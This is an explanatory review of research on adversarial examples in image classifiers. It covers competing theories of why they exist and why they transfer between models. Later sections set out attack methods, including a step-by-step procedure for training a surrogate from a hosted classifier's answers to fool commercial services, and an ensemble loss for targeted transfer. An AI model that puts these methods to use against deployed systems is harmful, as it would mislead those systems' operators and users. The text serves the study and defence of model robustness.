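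Another hypothesis was that classifiers fail because they learn only to separate classes, not what real data look like. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the data, might then resist. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can classify digits without a separate classifier on top. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary MNIST digits and 97.5% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. They acknowledged that testing one model can't rule out every form of generative training. A lecture by Goodfellow (2016), *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, gives a more general reason to doubt that generative training helps. Two models can describe the overall distribution of inputs about equally well and draw the boundary between classes in very different places, so training that rewards only a good description does not favor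 the correct boundary.

A third possibility was that each network has random quirks, which would cancel out if several networks were averaged. The researchers tested this with twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. The averaged ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples made against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those made against only one member. The error rate for a network on its own was 89.4%. The twelve networks shared a design and a training set, so the test rules out quirks of random initialisation but not weaknesses that come from the data or the design.

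These two experiments are evidence against rival explanations, but they don't show that linearity is the cause. To show that, the researchers needed a less linear model that fails less.

### Models that respond only near what they know

They found one in the radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF unit's output is highest when the input matches a stored centre μ and falls toward zero with distance in every direction, roughly as e^(−β‖x − μ‖²). A linear unit's output, by contrast, keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the unit's weights.

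A shallow RBF network still got 55.4% of the FGSM digits wrong at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. A system could refuse to answer when its confidence is low, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who only wants to prevent the correct answer.

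This is the paper's most direct support for linearity as a cause, because changing the kind of unit changed the outcome. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the RBF network was also a much weaker classifier, and a one-step attack may be a poor test of a model whose gradient gives little information about where its errors lie. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every version nonlinear enough to resist attack also had a high error rate on its training data. They concluded that networks are easy to fool because of the same linearity that makes them easy to train.

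De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, built on this idea with a unit that responds only to the largest scaled difference between the input and the unit's centre, so many small changes can't add up. Trained with true gradients, the largest of these networks reached only about 86% accuracy on MNIST. Accuracy rose to about 97% when De Alfaro replaced the true gradients with artificial ones that stay larger far from the centre. Under FGSM with ε = 0.3, such a network kept 94.9% accuracy, while a ReLU network fell to 2.0%.

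De Alfaro knew that FGSM might overstate these networks' robustness and also tried a search with many gradient steps and 20 random starts. Their accuracy stayed at 93.3%. But the same search left the ReLU network with 67.4% accuracy, although a single FGSM step had cut it to 2.0%. The search missed many adversarial examples that were easy to find, so its result is weak evidence that the new network has few of them.

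*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) likewise found that FGSM fooled deep RBF networks less often than an ordinary convolutional network, and that the RBF networks had very low confidence in their wrong answers. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues proved lower bounds on the robustness of shallow RBF classifiers in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024), but these models remain less accurate than deep ones.

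### Rubbish inputs

If a class score keeps rising in some direction, as the linear explanation suggests, a model should become very confident about inputs far from its training data, including inputs that belong to no class. Goodfellow and colleagues called these "rubbish class" examples. They are not adversarial examples as defined here, because they are not made by slightly altering a correctly classified picture, but the same mechanism could produce both.

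*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had made the topic current. Nguyen and his colleagues made "fooling images" with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates pictures and keeps those that a network classifies most confidently. On MNIST, fewer than 50 generations produced patterns that looked nothing like digits but that a network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder, and mutating individual pixels gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. An encoding that favours regular patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000.

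Goodfellow and colleagues replied that most of this effort was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to their MNIST models and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression erred on 59.8%, so the problem was not limited to deep networks. The RBF network made no errors.

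To make a CIFAR-10 network give a particular wrong label, Goodfellow et al. started from random noise and moved it one step along the gradient that raised the chosen class's probability. This succeeded in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. "Airplane" was the hardest class, but 24.7% of attempts succeeded, so even there a handful of attempts was usually enough.

The result fits the linear account well, but the noise was an easy case for it. About half of the values were negative, which no MNIST pixel can be, so these inputs lay far outside the space of possible pictures. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The network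 divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. A straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others keeps growing. In an RBF network, the outputs of all the units approach zero instead, leaving the classes nearly equal. Hein and colleagues noted that the theorem for ReLU networks doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

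Training on noise is only a partial remedy. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but a single gradient step from the noise could still fool it. Hein and colleagues had the same problem and instead trained on the most misleading input they could find near each noise image, which reduced the network's confidence much more effectively. The traditional remedy was to add an extra output for "none of these" with a constant score, but scores that grow with distance eventually exceed any constant. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes an extra class whose score also grows with distance, and proves that it dominates the original classes far from the training data.

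## Later explanations of why adversarial examples exist

Since 2014, researchers have proposed many other causes of adversarial examples, but none explains all the experimental results. The proposals differ most on whether the fault lies in the network, where better training might fix it, or in its training data.

### Is the path to an adversarial example straight?

The linear explanation assumes that a network's output changes at a nearly constant rate between a picture and its FGSM example. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions, so they wrote a program that finds every point where the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version enters a new region. Earlier studies had only sampled points along such lines.

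If the assumption held, the line would stay in one region, or at least cross regions with similar slopes. Instead, it crossed many regions, usually more per unit of length than a line in a random direction. The median ratio was 1.36 for an ordinarily trained network on one of the two image collections tested. The slopes also differed, with the gradient along the line departing from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average.

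Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance, so the robust networks were more linear. This counts against the claim that networks fail because they are too linear. The finding is still compatible with a narrower claim, that networks fail because their output changes steeply, whether or not it changes at a constant rate. A network whose output barely changes near a picture is both nearly linear there and hard to fool.

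### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin, who had used enlarged digits to criticise the linear argument, proposed an alternative called boundary tilting. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The training data do little to fix the angle of the boundary between classes in the directions where pictures hardly vary, so the boundary can tilt until it lies almost flat against the data.

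An example with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose one class lies near (1, 0), the other lies near (−1, 0), and the second input is always within 0.01 of zero. A classifier that uses only the first input has its boundary at a distance of 1 from both points. A classifier with the score x₁ + 50x₂ also labels everything correctly, because the second term never exceeds 0.5. But its boundary passes within 0.02 of (1, 0), so a tiny change, almost all of it in the second input, flips the label.

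Tanay and Griffin regarded tilting as a form of overfitting, which stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) should reduce. Their account explains how two equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in robustness. It also implies that an adversarial perturbation contains no real information about the class it leads the model to predict, but a later experiment contradicted this.

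### Errors are never far away in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a problem simple enough to prove results about. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Their networks made no mistakes on millions of random points, but a search found misclassified points close to correctly classified ones.

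This follows from the geometry of the sphere. Suppose that a classifier gets one in a million points on the inner sphere wrong. The errors are as far as possible from the other points if they form a single round cap at one pole. On a three-dimensional sphere, half of all points would then be at least 1.4 away from the nearest error. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, and the edge of a cap containing a millionth of the surface is only about 0.21 from the equator. Half of all points are therefore within about 0.21 of an error, although the other sphere is 0.3 away. Since no other arrangement would put the errors further away, the only way to push adversarial examples further away in this setting is to make fewer errors, whatever the design of the classifier.

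The proof depends on points being spread evenly over a sphere. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proved similar limits for other distributions, including some on the cube of all possible pixel values, but only by assuming that no class is too densely concentrated anywhere. Photographs probably violate this assumption badly, since almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. For highly concentrated classes, the theorem's guarantee is too weak to rule anything out.

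Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, which would be impossible if there were a fundamental barrier to robustness. Human vision is also a counterexample, at least for the small changes that fool ordinary networks.

### Too little data or too few parameters

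A training set can be large enough for accuracy and still too small for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, one per class, with opposite means.

In a simple case, each example has 10,000 inputs, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 3. A learner can use a single training example as the weights of a linear classifier. New examples then score about 10,000 in favour of the correct class, give or take 1,000, so the classifier almost never errs. But the weights also contain the training example's noise, which raises their average size to about 2.5. An attacker who changes every input by 0.4 can therefore shift the score by about 10,100 and fool the classifier roughly half the time. If the learner averages nine examples instead, much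 of the noise cancels out, and the same attack shifts the score by only about 4,700.

In Schmidt and colleagues' model, the noise can be large enough that one training example suffices for accuracy but robustness takes on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of values in each input. This lower limit on the examples needed for robustness applies to every learning method. Because the limit comes from an artificial distribution, it shows that a shortage of data can cause adversarial examples, but not how much it contributes to them in photographs.

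*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) derives a comparable requirement for the size of the network. About n parameters can be enough to fit n training examples with d input values each, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. If a network with p parameters fits noisy labels more closely than the true pattern would, its Lipschitz constant is at least about √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, n × d is about 47 million. With a million parameters, the formula gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of about 7.

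The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the inputs behave roughly like points on a high-dimensional sphere. Images of digits vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the true requirement may be much lower than 47 million parameters. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition. A large network can be smooth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will make it smooth.

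### Useful features that people do not notice

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the adversarial direction is often a real clue to the class, which people can't see but the network has correctly learned to use. The accounts above all treat it as some kind of defect.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

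- A feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each input: E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if it is useful and an attacker can destroy or reverse the agreement.

For example, if a feature's average agreement is 0.5 and an attacker can lower it by 0.8, the agreement becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class.

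Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the use of such features. Suppose again that a classifier has two inputs. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first input alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The best classifier that uses both misclassifies fewer than one example in ten million, but it relies mostly on the second input, and a change of about 0.12 moves a typical example to the boundary. The boundary is tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate.

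### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain such clues, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else that could help it. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a wrong class as a target.
3. They perturbed the picture until the classifier gave it the target label. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a limit, like the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues. The limit was an L2 norm of 0.5.
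4. They labelled the perturbed picture with the target class. To a person, the whole training set now looked mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their true labels.

In one version, they picked each target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". The second version is the harder test, because a model that learns from what a person can see in the training pictures will learn the wrong answers. They repeated the experiment on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

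| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. A network that had seen only dogs labelled "frog" and cats labelled "deer" could still recognise many real dogs and cats. If the perturbations had only exploited accidents of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing useful about real pictures from them.

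The random version is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack also shifts robust features very slightly toward the target class. With random targets, the image's original robust features are unrelated to the new label, so a network could learn from this faint signal. Goh trained a linear model on robust features alone, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger share than the comparison implies. When the target was the next class, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh found no leak in that version and accepted Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion for it.

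### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also make adversarial examples that contain no useful clue. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks for the same task and changed the attack so that each step pushed the target network toward the wrong class and the other ten toward the right one. This should cancel any pattern that all the networks use to classify, and leave only the peculiarities of the target.

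The modified attack fooled its target network in 98.6% of attempts under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, but fooled a freshly trained network in only 0.8%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target class. Each new network could learn either from the perturbations, which would lead it to give ordinary pictures their true labels, or from the visible content, which would lead it to give them the label of the next class.

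| Attack used to make the training set | Followed the perturbation (true label) | Followed the visible content (next label) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the networks learned almost nothing about the true classes. The results in the PGD rows also qualify the original finding, because under the L-infinity limit the network followed the visible content more often than the hidden clues.

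A second demonstration used data with no hidden clues. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and a little noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. To fit the mislabelled images, it had to change its answer between nearly identical inputs. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem describes this kind of damage from fitting noisy labels.

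Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that both kinds exist, and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. Their thesis was that fixing every such bug would still leave many adversarial examples, because even a perfectly trained network would use any clue that improves its accuracy. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, since other networks learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to fool them.

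Nakkiran also objected to the definition itself. Anyone can add a useless, easily disturbed quantity to a robust feature and get a "useful but non-robust" one, so every dataset has such features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but answer that the experiment does not depend on it. An attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled pictures would then associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail. The accuracy of 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence than the formal definition can express.

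### How common is each kind?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated the proportions. They trained four more networks that differed from the target only in their random starting points, and measured how much each perturbation changed the four networks' average output. They scored a change as 1 if it was as large as the usual difference in output between real pictures of the two classes involved. They counted a perturbation as a bug if it scored near 0, because it had affected only the target.

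On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful PGD examples scored below 0.1 when the L-infinity limit was 3/255. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs can evidently be exploited with smaller changes, but an ordinary attack mostly alters shared features when the limit is large enough.

The two kinds also behave differently when the image is altered slightly. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes of the sort they had used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. The two kinds respond to different training methods too. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average change needed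 to alter shared features stayed at 0.013 per pixel. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

These proportions depend on the assumption that whatever several networks share comes from the data. Networks with the same design might also share a defect, which the score would count as a feature.

### Crowded representations

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. Here a "feature" is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it passes on. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are present at a time. This is called superposition. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also activates others a little.

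On ordinary inputs this interference stays small and the network can learn to ignore it, but an attacker can make it add up. If a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.1, the first feature's activation rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The arithmetic is similar to the linear explanation's, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were rarer, the networks represented more of them in the same space. Vulnerability rose with this crowding, except for a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the crowding.

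Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, an ImageNet network, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Activations from the adversarially trained versions were easier to rebuild, which they interpret as less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD examples activated about 351 dictionary entries, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures, but FGSM examples activated only 128. These results fit the superposition explanation but do not show that superposition causes the failures of real networks.

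Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, got a clearer result with an artificial task in which they could recalculate the true class after every perturbation. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack strength produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the overlaps between class directions predicted their form. The predicted perturbations had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those PGD found, where 1 means the same direction. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, though Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary.

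Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it should if superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples in general. In small networks with hard tasks, the number of features fell, by up to 60% for ten classes. In large networks with easy tasks, it rose, up to double. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. These numbers are estimates from sparse autoencoders and vary with how the autoencoder is set up, but the increases are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory.

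Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues by suggesting that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer to pack in. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 faint ones. But the setup nearly guaranteed this result. The faint features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack's limit was a tenth of the average input's length, or around 1 with these settings, so an attack could swamp any faint feature.

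### Are people swayed by the same changes?

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon because people decide which changes should not matter. This raises the question of whether people really can't see the hidden features.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made perturbations that fooled a group of networks, then showed people the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and made more mistakes on these pictures than on ones with the same perturbation turned upside down, so reduced image quality alone did not explain the effect. The perturbations were fairly large, changing pixels by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels, and a person with more time could usually see what the picture showed.

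Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of one picture, each perturbed toward a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed toward "cat" more often than chance, although neither looked much like a cat. This held even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels.

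People therefore pick up some of the same clues, though much more weakly, since a small bias in a forced choice is very different from calling a panda a gibbon. This result fits better with the idea that perturbations contain information about real classes than with the idea that they exploit accidents of one network. However, both studies used attacks designed to fool several networks at once, so they provide little evidence about bugs of the kind Nakkiran made.

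### Which accounts can be true together?

Most of these explanations are compatible. Nakkiran's black and white squares show that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, the relabelled photographs show that useful hidden features can too, and the two results don't conflict. Ilyas and colleagues also think their account explains Schmidt's result, because a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each picture and so needs more pictures.

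The accounts differ on what should make a network robust. If the design of the network or the training method were the whole cause, changing only the data should not help. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training picture, they altered another picture, chosen at random, until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the first. They gave the altered picture the first picture's label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the process using an ordinary network's responses.

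| Training | Ordinary test pictures | Attack with L2 limit 0.25 | Attack with L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Training an ordinary network on different data made it much more robust, so the network or the training method alone cannot explain adversarial examples. But it was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on such a network still altered shared features, and concluded that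 the rebuilt pictures had contained non-robust features all along.

The features account and the superposition account make different predictions when the data stay the same and the network changes. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how faint it is in the images. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network where it has its own direction and fragile in one where its direction overlaps with those of other features. They varied the width of the layer just before the output in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions closely predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, so crowding in that layer explains little about the attacks once each class has room.

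## Why one adversarial example fools several models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools other models too, which researchers call transfer. Attackers can therefore target a model they can't inspect by making an example that fools their own model and hoping it transfers. The share of examples that transfer ranges from almost none to nearly all across experiments. It depends a lot on the size of the perturbation and on whether the attacker needs a specific wrong answer or just any wrong answer.

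### Transfer between small networks

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, while B had layers of different sizes. They then searched for the smallest change that made A misclassify each test digit, and tested B and C on the altered digits.

| Change to the test digits | Size of change | Error of B (other design, same half) | Error of C (same design, other half) |
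|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The change that fools A, enlarged | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel. B and C each misclassified 2.1% of the unaltered digits. The smallest changes barely transferred to C. Making them about 60% larger raised C's error rate to 43%, while random noise of that size had almost no effect.

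Size matters so much because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as the picture crosses A's boundary, and another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. The four-pixel classifier with weights −4, 4, 2 and −2 gave the slash a score of 0.6. Suppose a second classifier has weights −2, 2, 4 and −4 and the same constant, so it also gives the slash 0.6. The shortest perturbation that fools the first classifier, (0.06, −0.06, −0.03, 0.03), lowers the second one's score by only 0.48, so the second still outputs "forward slash". Enlarging the perturbation by slightly more than a quarter fools both.

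Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Szegedy and colleagues altered training digits to fool a network with two layers of 100 units, and these changes raised a linear classifier's error rate from 6.7% to 28.9%. Changes designed to fool the linear classifier were about as large, but the network misclassified only 2% of the resulting digits.

### Do different models share the same weights?

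Goodfellow and colleagues treated transfer as evidence for the linear explanation. If a network is nearly linear around a picture, any large enough perturbation that points roughly along the gradient will fool it, so the same perturbation can also fool a network with a somewhat different gradient. They also noticed that models often agreed on the wrong class. They suggested that all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that such a classifier learns similar weights from different samples of that data.

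To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to two shallow models. Softmax regression, which is linear, predicted the maxout network's wrong class 54.6% of the time, and an RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that gap came from the models' different error rates. On the examples each shallow model got wrong, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3% of the time.

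If the models had picked among the nine wrong digits at random, they would have agreed about 11% of the time. The models evidently have something in common, and the linear model has more in common with the maxout network than the RBF network does. But the test compared only the models' answers, and they might also agree because some digits look alike, so that most classifiers that stop labelling an image a 3 will label it an 8. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack in which a classifier labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. Goodfellow and colleagues took the RBF network's agreement as a sign that even this network behaves partly linearly, but the cause could also lie in the data, such as the useful but faint features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their hypothesis did not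 explain every mistake that transfers.

Results on photographs fit the idea of shared weights less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks and found them almost perpendicular to each other for most pictures, yet adversarial examples still transferred between the networks.

A weak alignment might reconcile the two findings. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would look like zero in a table of results but be nearly twenty times larger than chance. At that cosine, if the loss rose linearly, a perturbation twenty times larger than the one needed for the first network could fool a second, equally sensitive network. Liu and colleagues did need large perturbations. Changes of less than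 2 brightness levels (root mean square, on a scale of 0 to 255) fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly, so the researchers used changes of about 23 levels, roughly fourteen times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet.

### Copying a model through its answers

Transfer makes it possible to attack a model when the attacker can see only its answers. Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate on the labels that a target returned, and generated most of the training pictures themselves:

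1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the surrogate. A convolutional network suits most image tasks.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record the labels it returns.
4. Train the surrogate on these labelled inputs.
5. Make a new input from each existing one by shifting every pixel by a small step, such as 0.1, in whichever direction raises the surrogate's score for the recorded label. Return to step 3 with the larger set.

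After several rounds, the attacker runs FGSM on the surrogate and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. Step 5 concentrates the queries in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, which helps the surrogate learn where the target's decision boundaries are. Surrogates trained on random noise instead of these queries learned nothing useful.

The set doubles each round, so 100 inputs grow to 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. After the third round, a refined version makes new inputs from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round, so the total after six rounds is only 2,000. It also reverses the direction of the steps every few rounds.

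The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers. It classified 94.97% of ordinary digits correctly but misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial ones at ε = 0.3. The attack can work even with an inaccurate surrogate. When the researchers started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop's trackpad, the surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples.

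They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, again with ε = 0.3, using either a neural network or a logistic regression as the surrogate:

| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined version) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
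| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These rates show that the attack is feasible, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work on a typical commercial product. Papernot and colleagues created all three targets themselves by uploading MNIST to the companies' services. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a logistic regression, a type that FGSM defeats almost every time. The perturbation was also large, at nearly a third of the range from black to white. Against a target on the researchers' own computer, the transfer rate fell from 85.22% at ε = 0.5 to 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

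The surrogate and the target can be different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used logistic regression to make adversarial digits that fooled a linear support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold, so it has no gradient, but the surrogate can supply one. The tree also has no weights in common with a linear model, so shared weights can't fully explain transfer. However, any change this large may be enough to fool a tree. Deep networks were the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate.

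### Why a chosen wrong answer transfers less often

Most of these attacks counted as successful if the target gave any wrong answer. Making a second model give one particular wrong answer is much harder. Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of success on 100 photographs that all five of their ImageNet networks classified correctly. They made adversarial examples with one network or with four, then tested them on a network they had not used to make them.

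| Aim | Networks used to make the example | Average distortion (levels) | Success on an unused network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 1 | 23 | 61–95% |
| Any wrong label | 4 | 17 | 94–100% |
| A chosen wrong label | 1 | 23 | 0–4% |
| A chosen wrong label | 4 | 30 | 11–46% |

To see why, they took a photograph of an anemone fish and moved it across a plane in the space of possible images, recording each network's label at every point. The five networks roughly agreed on where the correct label ended. Further out, they gave different labels, and no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane. An attacker who only wants an error can rely on the boundary that the networks share, but one who wants a particular label also needs the networks to agree on what lies beyond it. This difference disappears for a classifier with two classes, as *Adversarial Machine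 Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes, because there is only one wrong answer.

Using several networks at once helps with both aims. If pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the chosen label, the attack minimises

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ)

where the α's are weights that add up to 1. This raises the average probability of the chosen label and favours changes that work on several networks over changes that exploit a quirk of one. Nakkiran's attack did the opposite by favouring such quirks, and its examples rarely transferred.

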